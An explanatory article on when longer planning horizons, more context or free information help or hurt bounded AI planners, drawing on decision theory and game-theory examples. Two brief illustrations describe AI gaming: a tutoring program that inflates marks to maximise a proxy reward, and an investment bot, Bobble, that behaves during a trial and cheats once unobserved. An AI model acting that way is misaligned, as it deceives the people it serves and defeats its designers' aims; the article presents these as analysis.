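# Does a longer planning horizon or more context always help an AI agent? The value of information for bounded planners

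## What do "planning horizon", "context" and "value of information" mean?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions that affect what happens next. Examples include a chess program, a warehouse robot and a language model that runs commands on a computer. How far ahead an agent looks and how much it knows about its situation limit how well it can choose. An ideal Bayesian agent, which reasons with exact probabilities and unlimited computation, never expects to do worse by receiving free information. Real agents search to a limited depth and use models that are partly wrong, so extra foresight or information can help them, make no difference or do harm. Which of these happens depends on distinctions that everyday words like "planning" and "knowing" don't make.

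### A baby that may be hungry

*Crying Baby*, a standard teaching problem, has most of the elements needed to define these terms. At each time step, a carer can feed a baby, sing to it or ignore it. The baby is either hungry or sated, but the carer cannot see which and hears only crying or quiet. The carer loses 10 points for every step on which the baby is hungry, whatever the carer does, and loses extra points for some actions.

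| Action | Extra cost | Effect on a hungry baby | Effect on a sated baby | Chance of crying afterwards if hungry / if sated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 5 | becomes sated | stays sated | 80% / 10% |
| Sing | 0.5 | stays hungry | 10% chance of becoming hungry | 90% / 0% |
| Ignore | 0 | stays hungry | 10% chance of becoming hungry | 80% / 10% |

Hungry and sated are the *states*, and feeding, singing and ignoring are the *actions*. The points are the *reward*, which is always zero or negative here, so the best total is the one closest to zero. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the carer may be in. The problem is *partially observable* because the carer's observations do not show for certain which state the baby is in.

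*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the usual AI treatment of such problems. The agent keeps a *belief state*, a probability for each possible state of the world, and revises it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. Suppose the carer starts at even odds and listens at the door, and that a hungry baby cries 80% of the time and a sated one 10%. Crying raises the probability of hunger to 89%, and quiet lowers it to 18%. Kaelbling and colleagues note that if the agent computes its belief state correctly, no further data about the past would improve its choices, so the carer needs to remember only the current probability of hunger.

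Few practical agents have such a compact summary. They rely instead on a *context*, which is everything the agent has observed and can still use to make its choice. For a language model, this is the text in its input, such as instructions, documents and the results of earlier commands. An observation that drops out of the context can no longer inform the agent's choices. *T1* (2026), on training agents for long tasks in a computer terminal, describes a run in which the software was meant to compress the history into summaries, but the summary length did not fit the context budget. As a result, 98.3% of the attempts at a full summary failed, leaving the agents with only a short fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

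### How far ahead an agent looks

The *planning horizon* is the number of future steps an agent considers when choosing an action. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* distinguishes planners that look a fixed number of steps ahead, those that look ahead until they reach some goal, however many steps that takes, and those with no end point. An agent that considers only immediate or near-term consequences is *myopic*.

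A carer with a horizon of one step never feeds the baby, because feeding loses 5 points and doesn't reduce the penalty for hunger on the current step. With a horizon of two steps, feeding gives −10p − 5, where p is the probability that the baby is hungry now, because a fed baby is certain to be sated on the next step. Ignoring the baby gives −10p − 9(0.1 + 0.9p), where the bracket is the probability of hunger on the next step and a point on that step counts for 0.9 of a point today. Feeding is better once p exceeds about 0.51. With a third step, the threshold falls to about 0.28, because the benefit of feeding now has longer to accumulate.

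The 0.9 is a *discount factor*, written γ. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret this as the agent acting as if the task had probability 1 − γ of ending at each step. The task would then last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. This number is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

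This horizon is approximate because discounting gradually reduces the weight of future rewards without cutting them off. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, defines the horizon more strictly as the shortest distance beyond which the remaining rewards carry no more than a chosen small share, ε, of the total weight. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, and it takes 29 steps to reach 95%.

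Lengthening the effective horizon can change an agent's choice and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fork whose right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. The branch's discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which is 0 at γ = 0, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 0 again at γ = 1. The agent takes the left branch when γ is very small or very large. At intermediate values it takes the right branch, pursuing a gain that the next step cancels.

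The effective horizon also affects whether gathering information is worthwhile. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner that counts only reward with one that gives extra credit for reducing uncertainty. At γ = 0.99, the second planner's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points on a diagnosis task and 22 on a bandit task (a choice among options with unknown payoffs). At γ = 0.9, this advantage disappeared. Both tasks require several observations to tell the possibilities apart, and heavy discounting removed most of the value of the later observations.

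*Lookahead depth* is a separate quantity. It is the number of steps a search expands, action by action and observation by observation, before it falls back on an estimate of everything that follows. That estimate is the *leaf evaluation*. For a search one step deep from belief b, the value of action a is

Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) U(b′),

where R is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over possible observations o, b′ is the belief after each of them, and U is the leaf evaluation. *Exact Belief State Planning*, a textbook chapter, works this out for the baby at even odds, with a leaf evaluation that puts a certainly sated baby at −2 and a certainly hungry one at −15. Feeding scores −11.8, ignoring −13.9 and singing −14.0.

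So a carer who searches to depth one feeds the baby, although a carer with a planning horizon of one never would. The difference is that the leaf evaluation estimates the value of all the later steps. A shallow search with a good leaf evaluation can therefore be more far-sighted than a deeper search with a poor one.

Most agents that search for a plan take only its first action, see what happens and search again from the new situation. This is *replanning*, also called receding-horizon planning. Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, studies agents that choose which questions to ask before making a prediction, and points out that an agent that searches two questions ahead can still ask four, because it searches again after every answer. An awkward side effect of replanning is that the agent may not follow the plan it evaluated. At even odds, the two-step carer's best plan is to ignore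 the baby on both steps, since feeding is never worthwhile on the last step of a plan. But if the baby cries after the first step, the carer plans two steps ahead again and feeds it.

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the planning horizon. By the chapter's formula, the baby problem has 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans, more than 14 million four-step plans and about 10³⁰ six-step plans. Discarding plans that are never best helps a great deal here (only two of the 27 survive), but in problems of realistic size an agent still cannot search every plan to the end. A *bounded planner* is an agent that cannot compute the best policy and so truncates, samples or approximates. All agents built for hard problems are bounded planners.

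The *task time horizon* reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, differs from a planning horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, such as half the time. It measures how hard a task is, not how many steps ahead the agent plans. METR (2026) also warns against misreading it as how long the AI can work independently.

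### Observing and computing

An agent can learn more by observing or by thinking. The *value of information* applies to observing, and is the expected utility of deciding after an observation minus the expected utility of deciding without it.

With even odds and two steps to go, a carer who can't listen at the door does best to ignore the baby, with an expected score of −9.95. A carer who can listen first will feed the baby if it is crying and ignore it if it is quiet, which raises the expected score to −8.56. Listening is worth about 1.4 points, and perfect knowledge of the baby's state would be worth 2. Both are worth exactly zero to a carer who plans only one step ahead, because nothing it could learn would change what it does. An observation has value only if it might change the carer's actions, and the planning horizon helps determine which actions it might change.

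Listening at the door carried no penalty, but an agent usually has to use up an action to get information. Singing to the baby loses the agent half a point, but it helps reveal whether the baby is hungry, because afterwards a hungry baby nearly always cries and a sated one never does. Kaelbling and colleagues don't distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information because, in their view, every action in general does both. For example, a robot that drives into a wall learns that it was in a dead end.

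*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) distinguishes external information from internal information, which the agent gets by computing. Suppose the carer puts the probability of hunger at 60%. It ignores the baby if it looks one step ahead, but feeds the baby if it looks two steps ahead, because it then values feeding at −11 and ignoring at −11.76. The probability of hunger is still 60%, since the carer has observed nothing new and has only drawn a further conclusion from what it already believed.

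The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the chosen action from thinking more, minus a penalty for the thinking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats computations as actions that change the agent's beliefs but not the outside world, so each one brings only a penalty until it leads to a better decision. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) likewise values a simulated step in a search by its effect on the action the agent finally takes. For the carer at 60%, the second step of lookahead improved the decision by 0.76 points, so it was worth doing if the penalty was smaller than that. The carer could not have known this figure without doing the calculation, which makes the value of computation hard to use in practice. An ideal agent has already drawn every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, so only a bounded planner can gain by thinking.

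The distinction matters most when there is *model error*, a difference between the environment and the model in which the agent plans. Suppose this particular baby becomes hungry with probability 30% per step, but the model uses 10%. Searching the model will not reveal the error at any depth, because simulated cries are not evidence about the baby. The carer can learn about the true probability from real cries if it can revise its model. Observation cannot replace computation either, because the one-step carer hears the crying and still does not feed the baby.

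Reasoning and gathering information are easy to confuse in a language model because both can add text to its context. When the model reasons in writing, it adds its own sentences alongside the documents and test results, but those sentences contain no new information from outside the model.

### Predicted value, collected reward and intended outcome

"Better" is ambiguous too. A longer horizon can change the value the planner predicts for its plan, the reward it collects when it acts, and how well the outcome serves the designer's aim. These three need not change in the same direction.

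When the agent's model is wrong, a longer horizon can raise the predicted value while lowering the reward the agent collects. In the earlier example of the carer at 60%, if the baby refuses the bottle, feeding loses 5 points and changes nothing. The one-step carer ignores the baby and collects −11.76 on average over two steps. The two-step carer feeds it, expecting −11, but collects −16.76 on average. The extra step of planning raised the predicted value by 0.76 and lowered the collected reward by 5.

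Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found the same split in a systematic test. They distinguish the horizon an agent plans with from the horizon used to evaluate it, and fixed the evaluation horizon at γ = 0.99. They generated 1,000 small random decision problems, estimated a model of each using 2 to 20 samples per state and action, and planned in the estimated model with different discount factors. As the planning horizon grew, the policies performed steadily better in the estimated model, but in the true problem they improved at first and then got worse. With more data, the decline began at a longer horizon.

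Even with a correct model, an agent's results may not improve when its predictions do. Sengupta proves that searching deeper cannot lower the exact value of the search, but it can lower the value of what a replanning agent actually does.

Collected reward can also diverge from the intended outcome because designers train an agent on a reward they can measure, a *proxy reward*, which may differ from what they want. *Agent Design Space* gives the example of a teacher who optimises student evaluations, and who may therefore let students off hard work and give them good marks anyway, while they learn little. If the evaluations come at the end of term, a tutoring program that plans only as far as the next lesson has no reason to inflate marks in the second week, but one that plans to the end of term does. If the longer-horizon program's model of the students is accurate, it will correctly predict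 excellent evaluations and receive them, even if the students learn little.

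## Why can free information not hurt an ideal Bayesian agent, and when does that guarantee fail?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent with consistent probabilities never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and an article that Hosiasson published in 1931. The exceptions are easiest to understand as failures of particular assumptions in Good's proof.

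### The proof

Suppose an agent must choose an act a without knowing the state of the world s. It has a prior probability P(s) for each state and a utility U(a, s) for each act in each state. Before it chooses, it can make a free observation with possible results e. For each result and each act, let

g(e, a) = Σₛ P(s) P(e | s) U(a, s).

The term g(e, a) is the part of act a's expected utility that comes from cases where the agent observes e. Adding up g(e, a) over every possible result e gives the total expected utility of a.

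An agent that decides now must pick one act for all the results together, so the best it can expect is maxₐ Σₑ g(e, a). An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result. By Bayes' rule, the act with the highest g(e, a) is also the act with the highest expected utility once the agent has seen e, so this agent expects Σₑ maxₐ g(e, a). Now let a* be the best act without the observation. For every result e, g(e, a*) is at most maxₐ g(e, a), and adding over the results gives

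maxₐ Σₑ g(e, a) ≤ Σₑ maxₐ g(e, a).

The expectation of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expectations. The informed agent can't do worse in expectation because it could choose a* whatever it saw.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* presents the proof in essentially this form and adds that the two sides are equal only if one act is best after every possible result. De Lara and Gossner's *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) shows that information has positive value if and only if some act that was optimal beforehand might stop being optimal. It gives an example with three options. The first pays 3 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, the second pays 2 in both, and the third pays nothing in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2. The second option is best when the probability of state 2 is between 1/3 and 4/5. If an agent starts at even odds, an observation that moves this probability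 to 40% or 60% is therefore worthless, while one that moves it to 10% or 90% is worth 0.475. An agent that starts at 4/5 is indifferent between the second and third options, so even an observation that shifts the probability by five percentage points either way has some value.

### A bet with a signal

One small example shows most of the exceptions. A bet pays +10 in state A and −10 in state B, and declining it pays 0. State A has probability 0.4, so accepting is worth −2 on average, and an agent with no further information declines.

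Now the agent gets a free signal that reads "A" or "B" and is right 80% of the time in either state.

| Reading | Probability of this reading | Chance of state A afterwards | Expected value of accepting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.44 | 73% | +4.5 | accept |
| "B" | 0.56 | 14% | −7.1 | decline |

The agent accepts after an "A" reading and declines after a "B" reading, which earns it 2.0 on average. It would have earned 0 without the signal, so the signal is worth 2.0, compared with 4 for a perfect signal.

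For a signal with accuracy q, accepting the bet only after "A" earns 0.4q × 10 − 0.6(1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 6, which breaks even at an accuracy of 60%. A 55% signal is too weak to make the bet attractive after either reading, so an agent that knows the signal's accuracy ignores it, and the signal's value to that agent is zero.

### Comparing one signal with another

Good's theorem compares a signal with no signal, while David Blackwell's 1951 theorem compares two signals, X and Y. It shows that three conditions are equivalent. The first is that every agent that maximises expected utility does at least as well with X as with Y, whatever its options and preferences. The second is that Y is a *garbling* of X, meaning that someone who saw only X could produce Y by adding random noise. The third is that an agent using X can achieve any pattern of behaviour it could achieve using Y.

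The 55% signal is a garbling of the 80% signal, because it can be produced by randomly reversing the 80% reading with probability 5/12. An ideal agent would therefore never prefer the 55% signal in any decision problem. Deleting part of an observation is also garbling, so an ideal agent never prefers a shortened version of its context to the full one.

Many pairs of signals have no such ranking. Consider a second signal that always reads "A" in state A but also reads "A" half the time in state B. For the bet above, it is worth 1.0, half as much as the 80% signal. For a different bet that pays 1 in state B and loses 10 in state A, the 80% signal is worthless, because the risk of state A is too high even after a "B" reading. The second signal is worth 0.3 for that bet, because its "B" readings are never wrong. Which signal is worth more therefore depends on the decision. The same is true of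 two ways to fill a limited context, such as a summary of a whole history and a full record of its last part, unless one can be reconstructed from the other.

### Misjudging the signal

Suppose the agent believes its signal is 80% accurate when the true figure is 55%. It accepts the bet after every "A" reading, and by the formula it earns 10 × 0.55 − 6 = −0.5 on average. Without the signal it would have earned 0, so the free information left it worse off by half a point on average.

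Good's theorem still holds in this case because it concerns what the agent expects by its own probabilities, and this agent expected to gain 2.0. It supports a claim about actual results only if the agent's view of the signal is correct.

An agent's beliefs about a signal's accuracy can be correct without being certain. If an agent correctly considers accuracies of 80% and 55% equally likely, it should treat the signal as 67.5% accurate and accept after an "A" reading. It gains 2.0 if the accuracy is 80% and loses 0.5 if it is 55%, for an average of 0.75. If it could find out the accuracy first, it would ignore the weak signal and average 1.0. In this example, trusting a signal too little is also less harmful than trusting it too much. An agent that believes an 80% signal is only 55% accurate misses a gain of 2.0 but does no worse than the 0 it would have earned without the signal.

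A source that selects what to show can hurt an agent more than a weak instrument can. Suppose a seller who wants the agent to accept the bet repeats the 80% test until it reads "A" and shows only that result. An agent that understands what the seller is doing ignores the reading and declines, but one that treats the reading as the result of a single test accepts every time and loses 2 on average.

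Skyrms gives a general condition for an agent to regard a coming change of belief as learning. Its present probability for a claim, conditional on later assigning that claim 70%, must itself be 70%. Its present probability then equals the average of its possible later ones, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. The agent that trusts an 80% signal expects its probability of state A to become 73% or 14%, with a weighted average of 40%, its present probability. If the signal is really 55% accurate, the later probability averages 43%, and an outsider who knew the true accuracy could predict that the agent's probability would rise on average.

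This condition can hold even when the agent learns nothing for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to evidence that makes a claim more probable without making it certain, such as a glimpse in bad light. Skyrms extends it to any change of belief that meets the condition, including one that comes from thinking alone.

### When looking changes the situation

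The proof uses the same states and acts before and after the observation. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false and examines the proof's assumptions. One is that looking changes only the agent's beliefs. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it is already used up when it is needed.

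The guarantee can also fail, less obviously, when an act is evidence about the state but doesn't cause it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a clear box holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Evidential decision theory values an act by the outcomes the agent should expect given that it does that act, so it favours taking only the opaque box. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, and the agent may look inside the opaque box first. Once the agent has looked, it knows whether the $1 million is there, so it will take both boxes to get the extra $1,000. It therefore expects $101,000 if it looks and $900,000 if it doesn't, and so, as Skyrms shows, it refuses free information.

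Skyrms also proves that Good's theorem survives in causal decision theory, which values an act only by what it causes. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes whether or not they look, so looking neither helps nor harms them. This does not settle which theory is right. If the predictor is equally reliable for people who get the chance to look, those who decline and take one box end up richer on average, so a supporter of evidential decision theory can defend refusing to look as sensible.

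When gathering information changes the situation, it is most often because other people react. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) credits Hirshleifer (1971) with showing that such reactions can reduce welfare. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 sacks in a wet year and none in a dry year, another harvests the reverse, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the sacks he ends up with. If they agree in advance to share equally, each gets 50 sacks for certain and a utility of 7.07. If both hear an accurate forecast before they agree, the farmer with a good harvest coming refuses to share. Each then has an even chance of 100 sacks or none, for an expected utility of 5. Before hearing it, both farmers would therefore have paid to suppress the forecast, even though it was free and accurate.

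Better memory can do the same harm. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) describes an investment bot called Bobble and a customer called Alice. Alice can walk away or start a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, she finds out and leaves. If it behaves, it gets her money and can then invest it honestly or run off with it. Suppose Bobble earns 4 for honest service, 6 for running off and nothing if Alice catches it or walks away.

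If Bobble can't remember whether the trial is over, it must cheat with the same probability x at both points. It then earns (1 − x)(6x + 4(1 − x)) = (1 − x)(4 + 2x). This is highest at x = 0, so Bobble never cheats, Alice can trust it, and it earns 4. With perfect recall, Bobble's best plan is to behave during the trial and cheat afterwards. Alice foresees this and walks away, so both end up with less. Berker and colleagues prove that such a loss can be arbitrarily severe for both players.

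The harm depends on Alice knowing about the upgrade. If she kept trusting Bobble, the better memory would raise its earnings from 4 to 6. Games differ in this way from ordinary decision problems, where nobody adjusts their behaviour to what the agent can know.

### A future self with other aims

An agent that gathers information before choosing leaves the choice to its later self. Good's proof assumes that the later self will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the act that the present self would want. Skyrms gives examples where this assumption fails. A prisoner expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. A compulsive loser updates perfectly and then picks the worst act available. Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will convince him that the rocks are safe, so he arranges not to hear it and to be unable to steer the ship if he does.

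A milder inconsistency is enough for free information to hurt. In a version of the earlier bet with the 55% signal, the agent knows the signal's accuracy, receives any winnings at once, and pays any losses a month later. When it chooses, it discounts anything a month away by a quarter, but when it judges the bet in advance, with both outcomes still in the future, it weighs a win and a loss equally.

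With no signal, the later self values accepting at 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 7.5 = −0.5 and declines, which is what the present self wants. After an "A" reading, the chance of state A is 45%, so the later self values the bet at about +0.4 and accepts. By the present self's standards, the signal lowers expected utility by 0.5, and the agent would give up some utility to avoid seeing the reading. The 80% signal does not harm this agent, because both selves agree on what to do after each of its readings. Information can hurt the agent here only when it moves the agent's belief into the range where the two selves disagree.

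### Beliefs without a single probability

Good's theorem applies to agents that have one precise probability for each state. Evidence often supports only a range of probabilities, and if an agent then judges each option by its worst expected value over that range, free information can hurt it.

Suppose a hidden mechanism links two coins so that they either always match or always differ, and the agent has no idea which. Each coin on its own lands heads half the time. A bet on the second coin pays 3 for heads and loses 1 for tails, so it has an expected value of +1 whichever way the mechanism works, and the agent accepts. But if the agent sees the first coin before deciding, its probability that the second coin lands heads widens from exactly 50% to the whole range from 0 to 100%, an effect called *dilation*. The worst expected value of the bet is now −1, so the agent declines. Because it declines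 whichever way the first coin lands, it would pay up to 1 not to look.

Iskandar (2026) shows in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that, under the worst-case rule, information never has negative value if the agent's possible policies include making the same choice whatever it observes. The paper's example of what happens without this condition uses the same pair of linked coins, with a bet that pays 1 if they match and loses 1 if they differ. An agent that is free to ignore the first coin declines the bet and gets 0. An agent that must accept after one face and decline after the other has a guaranteed value of only −1/2, because if the coins always differ, it accepts half the time and loses 1 each time it does.

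Iskandar's agent compares whole policies before it observes anything. The agent that refused a good bet after looking could still have accepted it, but by then it ranked accepting below declining under its own rule. An agent that uses the worst-case rule is safe only if it can adopt a policy in advance and keep to it. Iskandar describes his result as the one-decision counterpart of an effect that Bradley and Steele identified in sequences of decisions, where free information can be bad for an agent that can't choose to ignore it.

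Even when information can't hurt, imprecise beliefs make it hard to say what it is worth. In a model of care for people with side effects from chemotherapy, Iskandar put the value of perfect information at £329 per patient under one set of assumptions. Across mixtures of 12 defensible sets, the value ranged from £84 to £514, and the preferred treatment also changed.

The guarantee can also fail when an agent's probabilities are precise but violate *countable additivity*, which London and Mohseni list among the theorem's conditions. This condition requires the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities to add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Suppose an agent thinks that someone has drawn two whole numbers and that every whole number was equally likely each time. No countably additive probability can represent this belief. By symmetry, the agent gives the second number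 a 50% chance of being larger, so it declines a bet that pays 1 if the second number is larger and loses 2 otherwise. But once it sees the first number, only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger, so it becomes certain that the second is larger and accepts the bet. The agent therefore knows before it looks that, whatever number it sees, it will accept a bet it now considers bad.

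### Being unable to ignore what one has seen

Iskandar's coins show the value of being free to ignore information under a worst-case rule, but agents with precise beliefs need that freedom too. An agent that knows its signal is 55% accurate but must follow it anyway earns −0.5 on the original bet. A clerk whose instructions tie each decision to a test result is in this position, and so is a language model that can be swayed by irrelevant text in its context. The proof fails for these agents at the comparison with a*, the best act without the signal, because they can't choose a* after every reading.

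### What memory is worth to a single agent

The trouble between Bobble and Alice can't arise if one agent acts alone and chooses as well as possible. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies decision trees in which the agent can't tell certain situations apart. Extra information, or better memory of what the agent once knew, splits a group of indistinguishable situations into smaller groups. The agent can still treat the smaller groups alike, so every strategy it had before remains available and its best achievable result can't get worse.

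How much an agent can gain from perfect recall varies widely. In one example from the 2024 paper by Berker and colleagues, Dory sees which of n equally likely options chance has picked and must name it twice. If she forgets it after the first answer, she succeeds with probability 1/n, so perfect recall multiplies her expected payoff by n. In another, Lenny must choose left for the first half of n rounds and right for the second half, but can't remember which round he is in. His best strategy is to choose at random, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. But recall adds nothing for an agent that faces no chance events and always knows which decision it is making, because it can fix its whole plan at the start.

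The 2026 paper examines how large the gain from information could be under the most favourable payoffs. Suppose a buyer can't tell good cars from bad ones, and the two are equally likely. If he earns 1 for buying a good car or declining a bad one, and nothing otherwise, he averages 0.5. An inspection doubles his average to 1, which is the largest proportional gain it could bring under any non-negative payoffs.

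Berker and colleagues show how to find this maximum for any decision tree in which the agent never meets the same group of indistinguishable situations twice. Two outcomes of an informed agent's strategy conflict if no uninformed strategy could reach both. Each informed strategy has a fewest number of colours needed to colour its possible outcomes so that conflicting ones never share a colour, and the maximum gain is the largest of these numbers. (The exact definition allows fractions of colours.) For the car buyer, "bought a good car" and "declined a bad one" conflict, so the maximum gain is two. For an agent that forgets nothing, the maximum gain from perfect information is always a whole number. The maximum gain from recall can be a fraction, and is 2.5 in one case they construct.

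These numbers are hard to compute in the worst case. Deciding whether the maximum gain from perfect information reaches a given threshold is *NP-complete*, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. For recall, the same question belongs to a class in which even checking a proposed solution appears to be hard. The 2024 paper proved that computing the value of recall is NP-hard even for a given game with fixed payoffs and a single player. The gain from perfect information can be computed efficiently when only a few situations are indistinguishable from one another. In general, though, an agent can know that information will not hurt it and still be unable to work out whether it is worth a small fee.

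All of this concerns the best strategy, and an agent that improves its strategy one decision at a time may not find it. The 2024 paper gives an example where recall makes this problem worse. In a simple version, an agent moves left or right twice. Two lefts earn a reward of 1, right then left earns a tiny reward, and anything else earns nothing. If the agent can't remember its first move, it has to use the same rule for the second move in both cases, and improving one decision at a time leads it to two lefts. With recall, it can settle on going right first, left after a right, and right after a left. Changing any one of these decisions doesn't increase its reward. Its rule for moving after a left is bad, but it never goes left first, so it has no reason to correct the rule.

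### Which conditions a bounded planner breaks

Good's proof depends on the agent choosing the best act after every result, which a bounded planner doesn't always do. The planner's gain from an observation equals the value of the information to an ideal agent minus any increase in the planner's losses from poor choices. In the bet with the 80% signal, suppose a planner makes no mistakes without the signal but picks the wrong option in a fraction m of cases with it. Each mistake after an "A" reading gives up a gain of 4.5, and each mistake after a "B" reading accepts a bet worth −7.1, so the signal is worth 2 − 6m to the planner. If it errs in more than a third of cases, it is better off without the signal.

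Replanning breaks the assumption about the future self. The two-step carer in *Crying Baby* dropped her plan to ignore the baby and fed it because her later self considered consequences that the earlier plan left out. That change was an improvement, but replanning doesn't guarantee one, and deeper search can lower collected reward even with a correct model.

A planner with the wrong model also has the wrong idea of what its observations mean, so it fails the requirement of a correct view of the signal. The planner's own computations can mislead it in the same way. Skyrms points out that the theorem covers thinking only if the thinking is unbiased, meaning that an act's expected utility now equals the average of what the agent expects to calculate later. A planner that makes noisy estimates of many plans and believes the highest one violates this condition. The highest estimate is usually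 too high, and the error tends to grow with the number of plans compared.

Thinking for longer can also stop an agent from ever deciding. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always make another free observation and put off its choice. By Good's theorem, each observation is worth making, but an agent that makes them all never acts. In another of his cases, a demon has predicted which of two boxes the agent will take and has put the money in the other. Leaning towards one box is evidence that the money is in the other, so the agent can go back and forth without end. If it gets nothing for failing to choose, it would do better to pick a box at once.

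The remaining exceptions arise even with unlimited computation. If Bobble had perfect recall and planned flawlessly, it would still lose Alice as a customer, because she accurately predicts what it would do.

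## When does an agent need to look more than one step ahead?

By Good's theorem, an ideal agent never expects to lose by accepting free evidence. Most evidence takes time, money or effort to get, so an agent also has to decide which questions to ask and when to stop. The method that needs the least computation is to value each question on its own. This works well in many problems, but it fails when a question is useful only in combination with later ones.

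### How a one-step planner values a question

A one-step planner compares acting now with asking one question and then acting. Let h be the answers it has so far, A(h) the expected score of its best act given those answers, and c the cost of a question. The net value of question j is then

Σₒ P(o | h, j) A(h + o) − A(h) − c,

where o runs over the possible answers and h + o is the history with that answer added. This is the value of information minus the price, so a question that can't change the best act looks like a pure loss.

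A planner that looks d questions ahead allows for further questions after each answer:

V(h, d) = max{ A(h), maxⱼ [ −c + Σₒ P(o | h, j) V(h + o, d − 1) ] }, with V(h, 0) = A(h).

The search evaluates each leaf with A(h), the value of stopping and acting. At search depth d = 2 or more, it can assign value to a question that changes which question the agent asks next, even if it doesn't change the best act. But the amount of search grows very quickly with depth.

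### Five hidden coins

In Sengupta's *context-parity* problem, no question has any value on its own. The simplest version is a game with five hidden fair coins. Two form pair A, two form pair B, and the fifth, the *context*, determines which pair counts. The agent has to say whether the two coins in that pair match. It scores 1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it declines to answer. It can uncover up to three coins, and each one it uncovers lowers its score by 0.03.

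| Plan | Result | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncover nothing | declines | 0 |
| Any one coin | still 50/50, declines | −0.03 |
| The context and one other coin | still 50/50, declines | −0.06 |
| Both coins of pair A | right 75% of the time | 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44 |
| Both coins of pair A and the context | certain half the time, otherwise declines | 0.50 − 0.09 = 0.41 |
| The context, then the pair it selects | always right | 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 |

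The best set of coins the agent can fix in advance is one whole pair, worth 0.44. The last plan earns more than twice as much because the agent waits for the context before choosing a pair.

A one-step planner values every coin at −0.03, so it uncovers nothing and earns 0. A two-step planner values starting on a pair at 0.44 but still values the context at −0.03, because after the context it can uncover only one coin of the selected pair, which doesn't reveal whether the two match. So it uncovers a whole pair and earns 0.44, even if it plans again after the first coin. A three-step planner finds the plan of uncovering the context and then both coins of the selected pair, which is worth 0.91. Each extra step of depth raises the agent's score here, though a counterexample of Sengupta's shows that deeper replanning can lower it.

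If uncovering each coin costs 0.30, the two-step planner also uncovers nothing, because uncovering one pair is worth 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10. The context-first plan is still worth 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. At any price between 0.25 and 0.33, looking two steps ahead is no better than looking one step ahead.

These figures assume that the planner knows the probabilities exactly. Sengupta also tested planners that had to estimate them from 120 or 600 examples. The tests used blocks of two or three bits, with up to 10% noise in the correct answer. Planners that looked ahead to the full depth earned 0.44 more on average than those that stopped one question short of it.

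### When every shorter search is worthless

Sengupta proves a general condition for this kind of failure. If no set of fewer than k answers changes the agent's probabilities for what it has to predict, then an agent that searches fewer than k questions ahead always calculates that its best plan is worth exactly as much as stopping immediately.

This is because such a search ends before the agent has k answers. Wherever it ends, the agent's probabilities are the same as at the start, so the same act is best and has the same expected score, minus the penalty for asking the questions. This holds no matter how noisy the answers are or how many irrelevant questions there are.

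For example, suppose the agent must say whether the number of heads among three fair coins is odd. Looking at any two coins leaves the chances at 50/50, so a two-step search finds no plan worth following, however small the penalty for looking. With a penalty of 0.03 per coin, a three-step search finds a plan worth 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. If the agent misreads each coin 10% of the time, that plan is still worth 0.8³ − 0.09 = 0.42, and the two-step search still finds nothing.

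A companion theorem shows that if some fixed set of k questions is better than stopping, every search of depth k or more assigns a higher value to asking than to stopping. When the conditions of both theorems hold, k is the shortest depth at which search has any value, but getting its full value may take a deeper search. For example, with five coins at 0.03 each, k is 2, but the best plan needs a depth of 3.

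An agent also can't conclude that it doesn't need to look more than one step ahead just because every fixed set is worse than stopping. That is the case in the five-coin game at 0.30 per coin, yet the plan that adapts to the context is better than stopping.

### Steps that only prepare for other steps

The context coin gives the agent some information, but other useful actions give none when the agent takes them. Building a microscope, for example, reveals nothing about a cell, but it makes new observations possible. In *Capability-Gated Planning*, Hassoon and Dredze (2026) study agents that must choose between weak measurements they can make now and better ones that need preparation.

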